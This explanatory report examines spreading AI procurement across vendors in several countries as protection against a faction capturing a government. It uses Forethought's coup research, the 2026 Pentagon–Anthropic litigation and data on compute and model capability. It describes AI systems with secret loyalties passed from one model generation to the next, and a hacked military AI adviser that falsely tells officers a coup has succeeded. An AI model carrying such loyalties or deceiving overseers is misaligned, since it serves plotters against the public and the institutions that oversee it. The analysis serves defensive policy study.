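# Spreading AI vendors across countries as protection against capture by one government

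## What does spreading AI vendors across countries mean, and what should it prevent?

Spreading AI vendors across countries means buying critical AI from companies headquartered in more than one country, so that no single government can command all of them. A vendor is a company that develops AI models and supplies them to governments or other users. The practice is meant to guard against a faction, which is a small group, such as a leader and close allies, that seeks more power than the law allows.

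Suppose a ministry runs its most important work on models from three vendors. If one goes bankrupt, or an employee sabotages its model, two remain. But suppose all three have their headquarters in the same country, and a faction takes over that country's executive. The new rulers could order all three to strip out safeguards, hand over the ministry's data or stop serving the ministry. Because the vendors' managers live under the same police and need licences from the same offices, having three vendors protects the ministry against such an order no better than having one. If the managers give in, the faction has captured the vendors, meaning it has enough control over them to make their AI serve it or to deny that AI to others.

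A hypothetical example shows how much a shared government matters. Suppose a ministry uses three vendors from one country, and each has a 10 per cent chance of failing it for reasons of its own, independently of the others. The chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that a faction takes over the government and turns all three vendors against the ministry, the chance of losing all three rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1 per cent. Adding more vendors from the same country would hardly lower it. With one vendor in each of three countries, and the same 5 per cent risk in each, the chance falls to about 0.3 per cent. This assumes that a takeover in one country doesn't make one in another more likely, and that no government can command another country's vendor.

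### The 2025 report on AI-enabled coups

The idea comes from research on coups. In April 2025, the research organisation Forethought published *AI-Enabled Coups*, in which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar asked how a handful of people could use AI to seize a state, even an established democracy. They were considering systems far more capable than the models of the time, which would outdo the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking.

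The report argues that even dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, and those people can refuse. AI that replaces them could be openly loyal to one leader, which is the first of the report's three risk factors. The second is secret loyalty, where an AI system secretly serves a particular person or group while appearing to serve the institution that bought it. The third is exclusive access, where a few executives or officials keep the strongest systems for themselves and so can plan, hack and design weapons better than anyone who might stop them.

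Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think an executive at a leading AI company is the person most likely to plant a secret loyalty. Once AI systems do most of the company's research, the executive could order them to build the loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation would then build it into the next, until an army bought models that had it.

One of Forethought's proposed rules is that no military should develop its AI systems with a single provider; several independent AI projects should share the work. An appendix adds a "balance of production", in which several companies supply autonomous weapons in such proportions that one company's subverted machines could not carry out a coup alone. The proportions matter because, as Forethought notes, past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. The AI models behind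 the weapons must also come from different projects. If five arms makers all design their drones with one AI company's model, that company could subvert every drone.

The report discusses countries elsewhere, in a passage on who should have a say over AI development. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest that states could share decisions by agreement, as the United States, Britain and Canada did when the Quebec Agreement set up a joint committee on nuclear weapons. Or states could get a similar effect in practice by supporting frontier AI development (work on the most capable general-purpose models) and the supply chain for computing power in several countries. This second suggestion takes up a single sentence, and the procurement rule requires only that projects be independent, whatever their nationality. A requirement for different countries would have been hard to meet in April 2025,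 when, according to the report, every frontier developer was in the United States. Buying from vendors in different countries combines the procurement rule with the suggestion to support development in several countries.

### A plotter in the company, a faction in the government

The multi-provider rule is mainly a defence against secret loyalties, and a good one. Davidson describes how it works in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP. Two companies train their AI separately, and each company's systems audit the other's for hidden loyalties. An army could also install both systems on every robot, with one steering the robot and the other able to shut it down. A secret loyalty in the first system is not strong evidence that the second has the same one. A plotter in the first company has no authority over the second and must hide from it.

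A faction in government has authority over both and much less need to hide. A president who wants military AI that obeys presidential orders can present this as the ordinary right of a commander-in-chief, and an audit for hidden loyalties would not catch it because the loyalty would be open. Davidson drew this contrast on AXRP, where he said the president would be doing "everything in plain sight". He also thought a few companies might be in quite a weak bargaining position if the executive demanded models without guardrails.

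Forethought proposes remedies for the open case, including AI that refuses illegal orders, military systems whose command several officers must share, and contract terms that a government cannot alter alone. It concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to power. Each remedy needs someone who can resist the executive, which a vendor abroad might be able to do.

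A government can buy AI from many vendors and still put the same pressure on all of them, as American policy in 2026 shows. On 5 June President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in the military and intelligence agencies. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) promises rapid adoption of the most advanced models from multiple vendors. According to the summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), contracts must also prevent vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, the lawyers Barbee-Garrett, Crawford and colleagues (2026) interpret the memorandum as an effort to compel AI companies to comply with the administration's policies. An army has good reason to want systems that no supplier can switch off during an operation, but the same clause would remove a vendor's most direct way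 of refusing to serve a faction. Using several vendors on these terms protects the government from its suppliers but does little to protect the country if the government abuses its power.

Several vendors in one country are still better than one, as Davidson and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people at all kinds of tasks. They note that a government has limited attention and only one president, so the fewer the projects, the more closely each will become integrated with the state. More projects also mean more people with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing. A faction would probably need longer to force five companies to obey than one, and would find it harder to do quietly, but all five would still be under the same government's jurisdiction.

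### Two users of the idea

A country might look for AI vendors abroad because it distrusts its own rulers or those of another country, and these two reasons call for different purchases.

The first case is a country with a strong AI industry whose legislature worries about what a future president might do. The danger here is the vendors' home government, meaning the government of the country where they are headquartered. Domestic vendors are exposed to its pressure, while a foreign vendor might resist. But the executive usually does the buying, so a faction that controls the defence ministry can cancel the foreign contract. As Davidson observed on AXRP, nobody else can load rival AI onto military robots that the government controls. Much of the benefit would therefore have to come through bodies that can use a foreign model without the executive's permission, such as a parliament, a court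 or a regional government.

The other user is a country guarding against a foreign government. Most countries are in this position because they import their most capable AI. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, call them dependent states and advise their governments to encourage the use of at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, plus a fallback model that anyone can download, ideally with the computing done in domestic data centres. They were writing after Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models worldwide in June 2026 because of an American order requiring export licences. Their advice applies even without a faction, since a lawful government can also restrict access.

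A faction would make this second case worse. Davidson argued on AXRP that American companies will compete for foreign customers and drive prices down as long as power in the United States is divided. A dictator could force all of them to charge an extortionate rate, and buyers with no other source of powerful AI would pay it. Foreign buyers therefore have a real choice among American vendors only while power in the United States stays divided.

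One purchase can serve one of these aims and undermine the other. An American model might help the French parliament withstand a French faction, but it would also leave France more exposed to an American faction. A country that fears both has to decide which threat is more likely for each of its systems.

### The layers between a vendor and a user

An AI service has many parts, and they need not be in the same country as the company's head office, so describing a vendor as "abroad" is less simple than it has sounded so far.

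A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. With a hosted service, the vendor keeps the weights and processes the user's requests on computers it owns or rents, so it can change the model or end the user's access. With self-hosting, the user runs the model on computers it controls, either under a licence or by using an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The vendor cannot shut off a copy that runs entirely on someone else's machines. Self-hosting requires suitable hardware, though. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the Chinese company Moonshot AI recommends sixty-four or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI, for its open-weight model Kimi K3.

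Self-hosting does not remove a secret loyalty, because the loyalty is in the model's weights. Finding it depends on access. In an experiment by Marks and colleagues, cited by Forethought, auditors who could inspect a model's training data identified its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. Customers of a hosted service can normally only query the model.

| Layer | What it includes | What control over it allows |
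|---|---|---|
| Headquarters and owners | The company's legal seat, its shareholders or parent company | Giving orders to managers, or replacing them |
| Staff | The people who train and maintain the models | Planting a secret loyalty, or exposing one |
| Weights | The trained model itself | Running, copying or altering the model |
| Cloud | Data centres and the companies that operate them | Shutting the service down, or restricting what runs there |
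| Chips | Accelerators and the firms that design and make them | Withholding new or replacement hardware |
| Data | What users send and what the service stores | Reading it, or passing it to a government |
| Updates | New versions and security fixes | Changing the model's behaviour after purchase, or leaving it to age |

A buyer who judges a vendor's nationality by its address can get it wrong when a foreign company owns the vendor. DeepMind began in London, but Alphabet, the American parent of Google, owns it, and Woodward and Rogoyski count its most capable models as American products.

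A data centre's location can also be a misleading guide to who runs it. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) compiled data up to the third quarter of 2024 on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 per cent of total investment value, and for 56 per cent among projects with reported AI uses. The estimates are rough because they use investment as a proxy for computing capacity, and the researchers could not identify the operator for 36 per cent of the total value. Even so, a great deal of computing power is located in one country and operated by a company from another. The host government, the operator's home government and the government of the users whose data the centre stores may all claim authority over it. Richardson and colleagues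 distinguish such claims from actual control, which depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between states.

Chips are the layer below the operator. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu assess a country's claim to have its own computing power on three points: how much of it is on the country's territory, the nationality of the data centres' owners, and the nationality of the chip vendors. A country can do well on the first and badly on the other two. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) records a remark by Australian Senator David Shoebridge that goes further, saying that every layer runs on foreign-controlled infrastructure.

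*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) argues that losing control of one layer limits control of every layer above it. If two vendors from different countries rent servers from the same cloud company, that company's home government may therefore be able to exert some control over both. *Sovereign AI* (2025) points out that a country can store all its data domestically and still depend on foreign cloud services, programming interfaces and pretrained models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI now market products as sovereign. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these products can increase domestic control over some layers but often rearrange a country's dependence.

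Finally, a state can keep full legal authority over a service and still have no practical way to change providers, according to *Who Can Change Course?* (2026). Leaving a cloud provider may mean rewriting applications for a new interface, transferring large datasets, replacing the systems that check identities and monitor use, rebuilding customised models and retraining staff. A ministry that signs with three vendors in three countries but builds everything on the first one's tools would have to do all of this during a crisis.

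## When would a vendor abroad stop a faction from taking control?

A faction that takes over a government gains that government's powers over companies. Some of these powers work only if a company's managers, staff or property are within reach of the country's police and courts, so a vendor abroad may escape them. Others work on any company that wants to sell to the government, wherever it is based.

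### What a government can do to a vendor at home

Officials can start by demanding new contract terms and threatening to take their business elsewhere. They can also blacklist the vendor, which stops agencies, and often their contractors, from using its products. A compulsory order goes further by making the company do something, such as supply a model on the government's terms or stop supplying someone else. Officials can also prosecute the vendor's managers and staff, or threaten to.

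In 2026 American officials used or threatened to use all of these powers against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. This wasn't capture, because the officials held office lawfully, said they wanted Claude only for lawful purposes, and were subject to court review. But a faction in the same offices would have the same powers, and the records of two lawsuits contain a good deal of information about how those powers work.

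### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed history. Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude for work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law was not written with AI's surveillance capabilities in mind. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon switch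 to another vendor.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might subvert military systems, and keep it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin found the two threats hard to reconcile, since one implied that Anthropic was dangerous and the other that it was indispensable. But they worked well together as pressure, because Anthropic risked losing either its customers or its say over how Claude was used. Hegseth added that he had many other vendors to choose from, who "would never hold any veto power" over the department.

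Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during a six-month phase-out. Hegseth barred the military's contractors, suppliers and partners from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and by 3 March the State, Treasury, Health and Veterans Affairs departments had also moved to drop it. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

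The Pentagon based its formal designation on two laws, so Anthropic's challenge was split between two courts, as the law firm Jones Walker explains. In California, Anthropic asked Judge Lin to review the designation under the narrower defence statute and the two public orders. She suspended all three measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of speech by punishing the company for public criticism, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. The statute covers sabotage and subversion by an adversary, and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. She also noted that the department could still choose any AI vendor it liked.

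Challenges under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld the exclusion on 25 September by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, read the law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, even with good intentions. Anthropic had said that it has no back door or remote switch. Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deception and subversion, not at a contractor who openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned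 that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile, the designation under the 2018 law stands.

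### Which of these levers work on a company abroad?

| Lever | What American officials did or threatened in 2026 | Effect on a vendor abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Accept "all lawful uses" by a deadline or lose the business | Works only as far as the vendor needs that government's business |
| Blacklist | A supply-chain-risk designation and a ban on dealings with military contractors | Works, often with fewer legal obstacles, but only removes the vendor |
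| Compulsory order | The Defense Production Act, and an export order in June | Fails if the vendor has no staff, property or suppliers within reach |
| Prosecution | "Major civil and criminal consequences" | Fails while the staff stay abroad and their own government won't hand them over |

The difference between a domestic and a foreign vendor is clearest when a government issues a compulsory order. The export order that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using them, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). The same order would have much less force against a company in Paris or Seoul, though a government can also put pressure on a foreign vendor through the chips, cloud services and customers it depends on.

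The US government may well find it easier to blacklist a foreign company. Congress passed the defence statute in the California case out of worry about globalised supply chains, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or other hostile elements. Judge Lin supposed that the statute omits the usual procedures for barring a contractor because most hostile adversaries are foreign actors, who lack due process rights. Anthropic won in California largely on constitutional grounds that a company with no presence in the United States might be unable to use. Judges may also be more willing to believe that a foreign vendor is a security risk. At a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, two of the three appeals judges suggested that the government's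 lack of trust in an American vendor, combined with the unpredictability of AI, could be reason enough to exclude it.

A vendor abroad is therefore harder for a government to coerce but easier for it to remove. This is a problem for a country that fears its own rulers, because the faction may also be the buyer and could cancel the contract. A country guarding against a foreign government is better placed. A faction in Washington could coerce American vendors into hurting a customer in Denmark, but it could not cancel Denmark's contract with a vendor in a third country.

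### Three things a foreign vendor could do

The simplest way for a vendor to stop a faction is to refuse to help. It can put its refusal in the contract, train it into the model or withhold future versions, and the Anthropic case gives some idea of how well each would work. A contract will not stop a faction that is ready to break the law. The restrictions on the Pentagon's version of Claude were purely contractual, and Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, could not see the department's prompts, and could not alter or shut down a model after delivery.

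Refusals trained into the model are harder to ignore. In 2025, the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But a government usually tests a model before adopting it, so a faction could reject one that refuses too much. A faction that holds the weights could also try to train the refusals away. Forethought warns that almost any further training can make a model depart from its original rules.

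Withholding new versions is the vendor's most durable way to refuse, and the appeals court's majority treated it as a real power over the Pentagon. But it takes months to work, and a coup may be over in days. Any refusal also fails if another capable vendor agrees, as OpenAI did in February, although it had reportedly settled on a "safety layer" with the Pentagon. Amodei dismissed that layer as theatre.

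A foreign vendor could instead check what other vendors' systems do. In the mildest version, its model reads the logs and reports suspicious orders to a court or a parliamentary committee. Forethought proposes that AI systems alert independent people when somebody asks for help with a coup. If the alarm were run from abroad, a faction would find it hard to silence it by threatening its makers. In a stronger version, certain actions can't go ahead without the foreign system's approval. Few armed forces would willingly grant such a veto, because it could block a lawful operation as easily as an unlawful one, and the vendor's home government might control it. Hegseth used the word "veto" even for contract terms that Anthropic could not enforce.

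Third, a vendor abroad could supply people outside the executive: courts, parliament, the press and the opposition. Forethought recommends that when developers can't release powerful strategic AI to the public, they give a range of trusted outsiders the same level of access as the head of state. These outsiders would include legislators from several parties, journalists and officials of friendly foreign governments. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of an army's staff rely on one AI adviser, and plotters hack it so that it tells every officer that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Officers who could consult a system the plotters didn't control might find out that this was false.

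This use needs the least cooperation from the executive, but it requires access to the vendor that doesn't depend on it. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, the agency that buys for the federal government, arranged to deliver Claude to all three branches. On 27 February it announced it was suspending Anthropic's models on the agency's own AI platform. A parliament or court that gets its AI through such an agency could lose access through a single decision of the agency's.

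A blacklist can also frighten private customers. More than a hundred companies asked Anthropic what the government's measures meant for them, and one partner switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised government contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A newspaper whose owner also holds government contracts would face the same decision about a blacklisted foreign vendor.

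### An example with invented numbers

The protection a foreign vendor gives depends on how many vendors the faction needs. Extending the example of the ministry with three vendors shows this. The numbers are again invented, and only the comparisons between them matter. Each vendor still has an independent 0.1 chance of falling for reasons of its own, but there is now a 0.2 chance that a faction captures the home government and every home vendor with it. For now, the foreign vendors are out of reach of any faction in government.

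Take first a system in which an action goes ahead only if all three vendors' models allow it. With three home vendors, the faction gets them all if it captures the government (0.2), or if it doesn't (0.8) and all three fall separately:

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.2008, or about 0.20

Now replace two of the home vendors with foreign ones. The remaining home vendor falls with a probability of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, and each foreign one with a probability of 0.1:

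0.28 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0028, or about 0.003

The risk is now some seventy times smaller, but only because the home government has no hold on the foreign vendors. Suppose that a captured government could bring both of them down together half the time, perhaps by threatening a supplier they share. In the other half, they still have to fall separately. The chance of losing both after a capture is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.505, and the total becomes:

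0.2 × 0.505 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1018, or about 0.10

Half the original risk has come back. If the government could do this only one time in ten, the risk would still be about 0.02, eight times as high as with no hold.

The picture changes if one compliant vendor is enough. The faction then fails only if all three vendors stand. With three home vendors, that requires an uncaptured government and three sound companies, so the faction's chance is:

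1 − 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.4168, or about 0.42

With one home vendor and two foreign ones, the home vendor stands with a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and each foreign vendor with a probability of 0.9:

1 − 0.72 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.4168, again about 0.42

Spreading the vendors gains nothing here, because a captured government needs only the vendor that stayed at home.

So far the foreign governments have been perfectly safe, which is generous. Let the three vendors sit in three countries, each with the same 0.2 risk of capture. Each vendor then stands with a probability of 0.72, and the chance that somebody compromises at least one of them is:

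1 − 0.72 × 0.72 × 0.72 = 0.627, or about 0.63

If a single captured vendor could leak the ministry's secrets, using vendors abroad raises the risk of a leak from 0.42 to 0.63. The chance that all three vendors are captured is only 0.28 × 0.28 × 0.28, or about 0.02, and even then three different factions with different aims might have captured them.

Spreading vendors across countries helps when a faction needs all of them to cooperate. It can provide a check on autonomous weapons if the faction has to get every vendor's system to approve an order. It can also keep the opposition supplied, because a faction that wants to leave its opponents without AI has to cut off all their vendors. It does little against surveillance, propaganda or planning, for which one model under the faction's control may be enough. Giving each vendor a veto also makes the army easier to paralyse, because an attacker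 needs only one of them to stop an operation.

### Foreign guards and rival forces

Rulers have long tried something similar with soldiers, hiring foreigners because they had no local family or party to plot with. Byzantine emperors kept the Varangian Guard, at first largely Scandinavians and Rus, and hundreds of Swiss Guards died defending the French king's palace in 1792. But foreign guards were not always loyal, and Turkish guards murdered the Abbasid caliph al-Mutawakkil in 861. These famous cases are not a fair sample, and the guards protected rulers from their subjects, whereas a foreign AI vendor would have to protect a constitution from a ruler who may be paying it. There is better evidence on counterbalancing, which means setting other armed forces against the regular army. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) uses data from many countries and sixteen case studies to show that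 counterbalancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed, mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist, and less by making coordination harder. It does not make attempts rarer, and creating a new force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of De Bruin's later book, reports that the danger comes from new militias and intelligence services, while presidential guards and militarised police have no significant effect. In an interview, Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, she attributes some of these attempts to resentment in the army and adds that counterbalancing makes a coup attempt more likely to escalate to civil war. If AI vendors resemble armed forces in this respect, their number matters less than whether at least one has a reason to resist and the means to do so.

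### Could the faction simply drop the foreign vendor?

The risk of 0.003 in the example depends on the foreign vendors still being in place when the faction acts. A faction that controls purchasing can replace them with domestic vendors and bring the risk back to 0.20. The protection lasts only if dropping the foreign vendors would be slow, visible or unlawful.

How long it takes to remove a vendor's model depends on how deeply it is built into the work. The American personnel office could block Claude in a day, while the Pentagon allowed itself 180 days to remove it from its systems. A model that only checks other models is easier to remove than one that does the work, because the work can continue without it, perhaps even faster. Engineers could make the checker harder to remove by building weapons that accept an order only if it carries the checker's digital signature. A faction would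 then have to cancel the contract and also find technicians or AI systems willing to modify the weapons.

Publicity alone does little to stop a faction from removing a foreign vendor. Under the defence statute, the Secretary must put the decision in writing, explain why milder measures would not be enough, and notify committees of Congress. Hegseth sent the letters, but they did not describe any milder measures he had considered, and he and the president had already announced the ban on social media. A faction may be willing to act in public if it can present the removal as patriotic, and it would have a reasonable argument, since depending on a foreign vendor carries security risks. Parliament could make a removal a clearer warning by deciding in advance what should follow, such as an automatic hearing or a suspension of the system concerned.

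The law has more force, at least while courts still function. Anthropic sued on 9 March, and Judge Lin issued an order in its favor seventeen days later. The administration then lifted the labels covered by her case and allowed federal staff and contractors to keep using Claude, according to PBS News' *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. Her order protected Anthropic from punishment, but it expressly left the Pentagon free to switch to other providers by lawful means.

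To keep a foreign checker in place, a country would need a law that protects both the checker's position and the company that holds it. The law could bar certain systems from running without a second vendor from another country, require the consent of a court or a parliamentary committee to replace that vendor, and require that the vendor be paid from a budget the executive doesn't control.

This protection would be weakest in an emergency. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic while the case went on. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records that the judges were reluctant to manage how the department obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict". In September the majority also accepted that urgency allowed the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic first and hear its objections afterwards. A faction could also claim urgency to remove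 a vendor that was checking the government's AI systems. The law could let the executive remove the vendor at once in an emergency, but only if the systems it was checking go back to human control until a replacement is in place.

A leader with enough time and support could get around all of these safeguards. Forethought still expects removable safeguards to prevent some coups, because many leaders would try to seize power only if they happened to be in a position to do it. It also says that removing a safeguard is harder to justify if it interferes little with everyday work. That favours a foreign model that reads logs in the background over one that must approve every order.

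## How many countries have developers good enough to rely on?

Nearly all of the most capable AI comes from the United States and China, and the American models lead. France has a developer whose newest model is close to the Chinese ones on some tasks. A few other countries can train their own general-purpose models, but these are much weaker. A government that wants vendors in different countries therefore has a reasonable choice of vendors for routine work but very little choice for its hardest problems.

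### Where the computing power and the best models are

According to Woodward and Rogoyski, about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI and all fifty of the top-ranked models are in the United States and China. They took both figures from the Sovereign AI Index of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, which had itself taken them from elsewhere.

For computing power, CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the August 2026 edition of the index, cites a June 2025 analysis by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the total performance of the world's clusters of GPUs, the most common AI chips, and China had 15 per cent. The combined 90 per cent is well over a year old, and it counts machines by location, not by owner. It also came from a small sample, which Epoch AI's *GPU clusters*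 puts at 10 to 20 per cent of world capacity. Epoch AI thought the sample was broadly representative, but it no longer maintains the dataset.

A newer estimate from customs and production records gives a lower total. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, or about 82 per cent together. The methods behind the two estimates differ too much to show that other countries have gained ground. China's share is especially uncertain because of smuggling. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the computing power in China. Ownership is also concentrated, with five American companies holding an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

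For the figure of fifty models, CNAS relied on LMArena, a leaderboard on which people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In its August edition, which used the 30 July ranking, CNAS wrote that "virtually all" top models came from the two countries, rather than all fifty. The change is slight, and votes on short answers are a poor guide to how well a model does long technical work.

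### Mistral Large 4

Mistral, a company in Paris, is the main Western alternative to American vendors. It released a preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and published the weights later that month. Mistral trained the model from scratch in about two months, on 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres, according to Franzen (2026) in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*.

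Mistral published these comparisons with Chinese open-weight models, in per cent:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding through a command line) | FrontierCode 2.0 (code good enough for a project to accept) | Cyber Index (finding, reproducing and fixing security flaws) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 41 | 19.7 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 31 | 19.3 | 57 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 17.8 | 36 |
| Kimi K3 | 21 | 17.3 | 41 |

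Vendors usually choose benchmarks that flatter them, and these are mostly about code. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) reports that Large 4 scores 26 on the broader Intelligence Index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. That puts it tenth of 23 models, behind the leading Chinese open-weight ones, though Maier still considers it the strongest open-weight model from outside China.

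The gap to the best closed models, whose vendors do not release the weights, is larger. Mistral reported blind comparisons of code in which graders preferred Large 4 to Kimi K3 on 64 per cent of prompts, but preferred Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 on 78 per cent. The French trade publication LeMagIT, in *Open weight* (2026), judges that the preview cannot rival Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and names the cost of running it as its greatest weakness.

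Large 4 scored 82 per cent on a test of reproducing and then repairing a real software flaw, while several leading closed models scored near zero because, as Maier explains, they refused. This advantage has little to do with raw ability, but it alone might lead a ministry's security team to want a second vendor.

### Chinese models and everyone else's

China has several strong developers, including Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models. They compete and publish the weights of many of their models, but they share a home government, so they add only one country to a ministry's list.

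Canada's Cohere sells general-purpose models, but it is not a frontier developer by the measure in California's AI safety law, which starts at 10²⁶ operations of training computation. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, placed both Cohere and Mistral below that line in July. Large 4 came later but is probably below it too. If each of its 4,000 chips managed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a reasonable guess for this type of chip, sixty days of training would come to:

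4,000 × 10¹⁵ × 5.2 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ operations

The estimate is a fifth of the threshold. It leaves out the later rounds of training and could be off by a factor of two or so, but it would have to be too low by a factor of five to change the answer.

South Korea's most substantial effort in CNAS's index is A.X K1, a model with 519 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training). A consortium led by SK Telecom trained it from scratch with government support, using up to 1,536 Nvidia chips for about 73 days. Anyone may download it and use it commercially.

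Japan and the Gulf states have spent far more than one would guess from their models. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the public investment that CNAS could trace. The UAE produced the open-weight Falcon models and, according to reports cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, has put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, at home and abroad. It also accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China, so a customer worried about Washington would gain less from an Emirati vendor than they might expect from its location. Japan invests in targeted domestic models as a fallback. Britain has programmes for computing power, models and data, but its best-known developer, DeepMind, is American-owned.

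CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) finds that all the government-backed models trained from scratch in such countries lag far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Size is only a rough guide to ability, but a fortyfold difference is hard to make up for with better training.

### The gap in months

Researchers often measure how far one group of models trails another by how long ago the leaders released a model about as good as the followers' best today. The most careful recent estimate comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers only hacking and related skills. It compared GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with earlier closed models. On seventy short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released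 four months before it. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it was closer to Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. That gives a delay of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

### The British and American test of Kimi K3

In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's newly released Kimi K3. They published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

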